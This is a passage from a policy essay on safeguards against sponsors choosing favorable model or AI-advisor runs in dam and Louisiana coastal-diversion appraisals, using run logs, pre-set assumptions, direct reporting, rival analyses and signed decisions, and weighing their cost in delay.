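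An auditor in Louisiana would have had to weigh the lawyers' argument that the two models had different purposes. The argument has some merit, because a model built to design a channel may be poor at predicting changes across a whole basin. But both models predicted how much land the project would add by year 50, so the difference in purpose was a reason to explain the gap between the results rather than omit one.

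Saltelli and colleagues support their principles with examples but don't test whether governments that follow them make better decisions. Their model of good practice is weather forecasting, but weather modelers have checked millions of forecasts against reality, and dam planners have no comparable record. An audit also depends on the auditor's judgment, so a sponsor who picks the auditor can probably get a lenient audit.

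### Safeguards and how to get around them

The most direct way to stop sponsors from picking favorable runs is to log the purpose, inputs, date and result of every run. Software can keep such a log almost for free, though reviewers need time to read it. The approving body or the AI provider should hold the log, because a sponsor can keep its own log private, as happened with the full FTN report. A sponsor can still try out assumptions on another AI system and repeat only the most favorable run on the logged one. Logging can also discourage useful work. Much of FTN's modeling tested extreme conditions so that the state could prepare for them, and engineers will run fewer such tests if opponents can present any bad result as the forecast. Stating the purpose before each run would reduce that risk. No trial seems to have shown that such logs improve decisions on dams.

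There is better evidence for fixing assumptions in advance, but it comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large American trials on heart disease. Researchers began to register their main measure of success beforehand in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

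For a dam, the sponsor would commit to a reference class, a discount rate and a set of river futures before running the appraisal. It could still cheat by secretly doing 20 runs first and registering the assumptions that produced the $1.2 billion result. The approving body can prevent this by choosing the main assumptions itself. Committing in advance does make the appraisal somewhat rigid. Louisiana's engineers reduced the number of gates from four to three during design, and the state believes such changes made new modeling necessary. A sponsor therefore needs to be able to amend its assumptions, as long as it records the date, the reason and the results under both versions.

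Sending the advisor's report to the sponsor and the approving body at the same time would make it harder to hide an unfavorable study. In Louisiana, FTN's results had to pass through another engineering firm and the state before they could reach the Corps, and the contractor drafting the impact statement later said it had never received the relevant reports.

Sending the forecast directly to the regulator would also protect the people who do the analysis. In emails obtained by ProPublica, a manager at a consulting firm wrote that the firm would lose its contract if it didn't change the findings of its survey of historic sites for a Louisiana grain elevator. The firm stood by the edited version and called the original a draft. The Army Corps of Engineers later rejected the survey, according to The Lens' *Army Corps questions cumulative environmental and health impact* (2022). A company that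 sells an AI advisor also has a contract to lose. But sponsors may stop asking awkward questions if the regulator can read the answers, or may ask them on a different system. One exception might be a short private period for correcting errors, after which the regulator would receive both versions.

A rival analysis is more expensive, but it can find problems that the sponsor's team never looked for. In Mississippi, local officials promoted a lake on the Pearl River as flood protection. Mississippi Free Press' *U.S. Corps of Engineers Report One Lake Plan Not Best* reports that the Corps estimated the cost in the billions of dollars, not the millions. A second analysis can change the figures a great deal, though it isn't always right.

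The two sides need roughly equal resources because officials often split the difference. Suppose the sponsor shows its best run and the opponent shows its worst. If each has done 20 runs, the midpoint should be about $0.26 billion, the true average. If the sponsor can afford 1,000 runs and the opponent only five, the midpoint rises to $0.78 billion, almost the sponsor's original claim. AI could make it cheaper to match resources, since both sides can buy the same system. A sponsor could still withhold data or choose a weak rival, and two teams that use the same system may repeat its errors.

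Finally, one named person should sign the decision and explain in writing why the advice supports it, so that a minister can't as easily say that the model decided. Saltelli and colleagues point out that nobody may be accountable for a failed model in the way an engineer is accountable for a bridge that falls. The approving body would need an official with enough time and expertise to disagree with the AI. Otherwise the signature would be a weak safeguard, because a sponsor would be happy to have a junior official approve whatever is submitted.

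In Louisiana, a professional engineer vouched for the technical work by stamping FTN's models, but the stamp did not determine who received the results. A signature can also make officials too cautious. Wrongful refusals are hard to see, so an official whose name is on the decision has a personal reason to refuse.

### The case that safeguards mainly add delay

Critics can argue that large projects already face too many checks. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, cites federal figures showing that environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average and that a quarter took more than six. In 1981, officials had expected most to take no more than 12 months. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, criticizes the recent cuts to environmental review but traces them partly to good-faith calls to build housing and public transportation faster. New safeguards could slow projects further,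 and opponents could go to court and quote any result from a log of a thousand runs.

The official forecast was that the diversion would build about 630 acres of land a year on the Louisiana coast over its first decade, so a three-year pause to study FTN's model would have postponed nearly 1,900 acres. If the study had changed nothing, the state would have lost that time for no benefit.

But the lawyers may have overestimated the delay from disclosure, which they thought would push the decision from December to January at best. The state formally sent the Corps the report on March 7, 2025, and by March 31 the Corps had concluded that the report would not affect the permit. This suggests that the state could have asked the Corps, though it doesn't prove that an early review would have been quick, because reviewing an existing permit is easier than rewriting an impact statement and the Corps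 soon changed its mind.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the safeguards are to change the decision. At the sponsor's 50% odds of a wet river, the full dam is worth $0.26 billion and the staged dam $0.35 billion. Suppose officials would otherwise approve the full dam, and the safeguards have a chance s of making them choose the staged one. At a discount rate of 5%, a one-year delay pays if:

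(0.26 + 0.09 × s) / 1.05 > 0.26

This holds if s is above about 14%. The threshold is 46% for a three-year delay and just over 1% for a one-month delay. A log and a list of fixed assumptions should take days to set up, so they can easily pass this test. A full rival analysis that takes three years would probably fail it unless officials already had good reason to doubt the sponsor's forecast.
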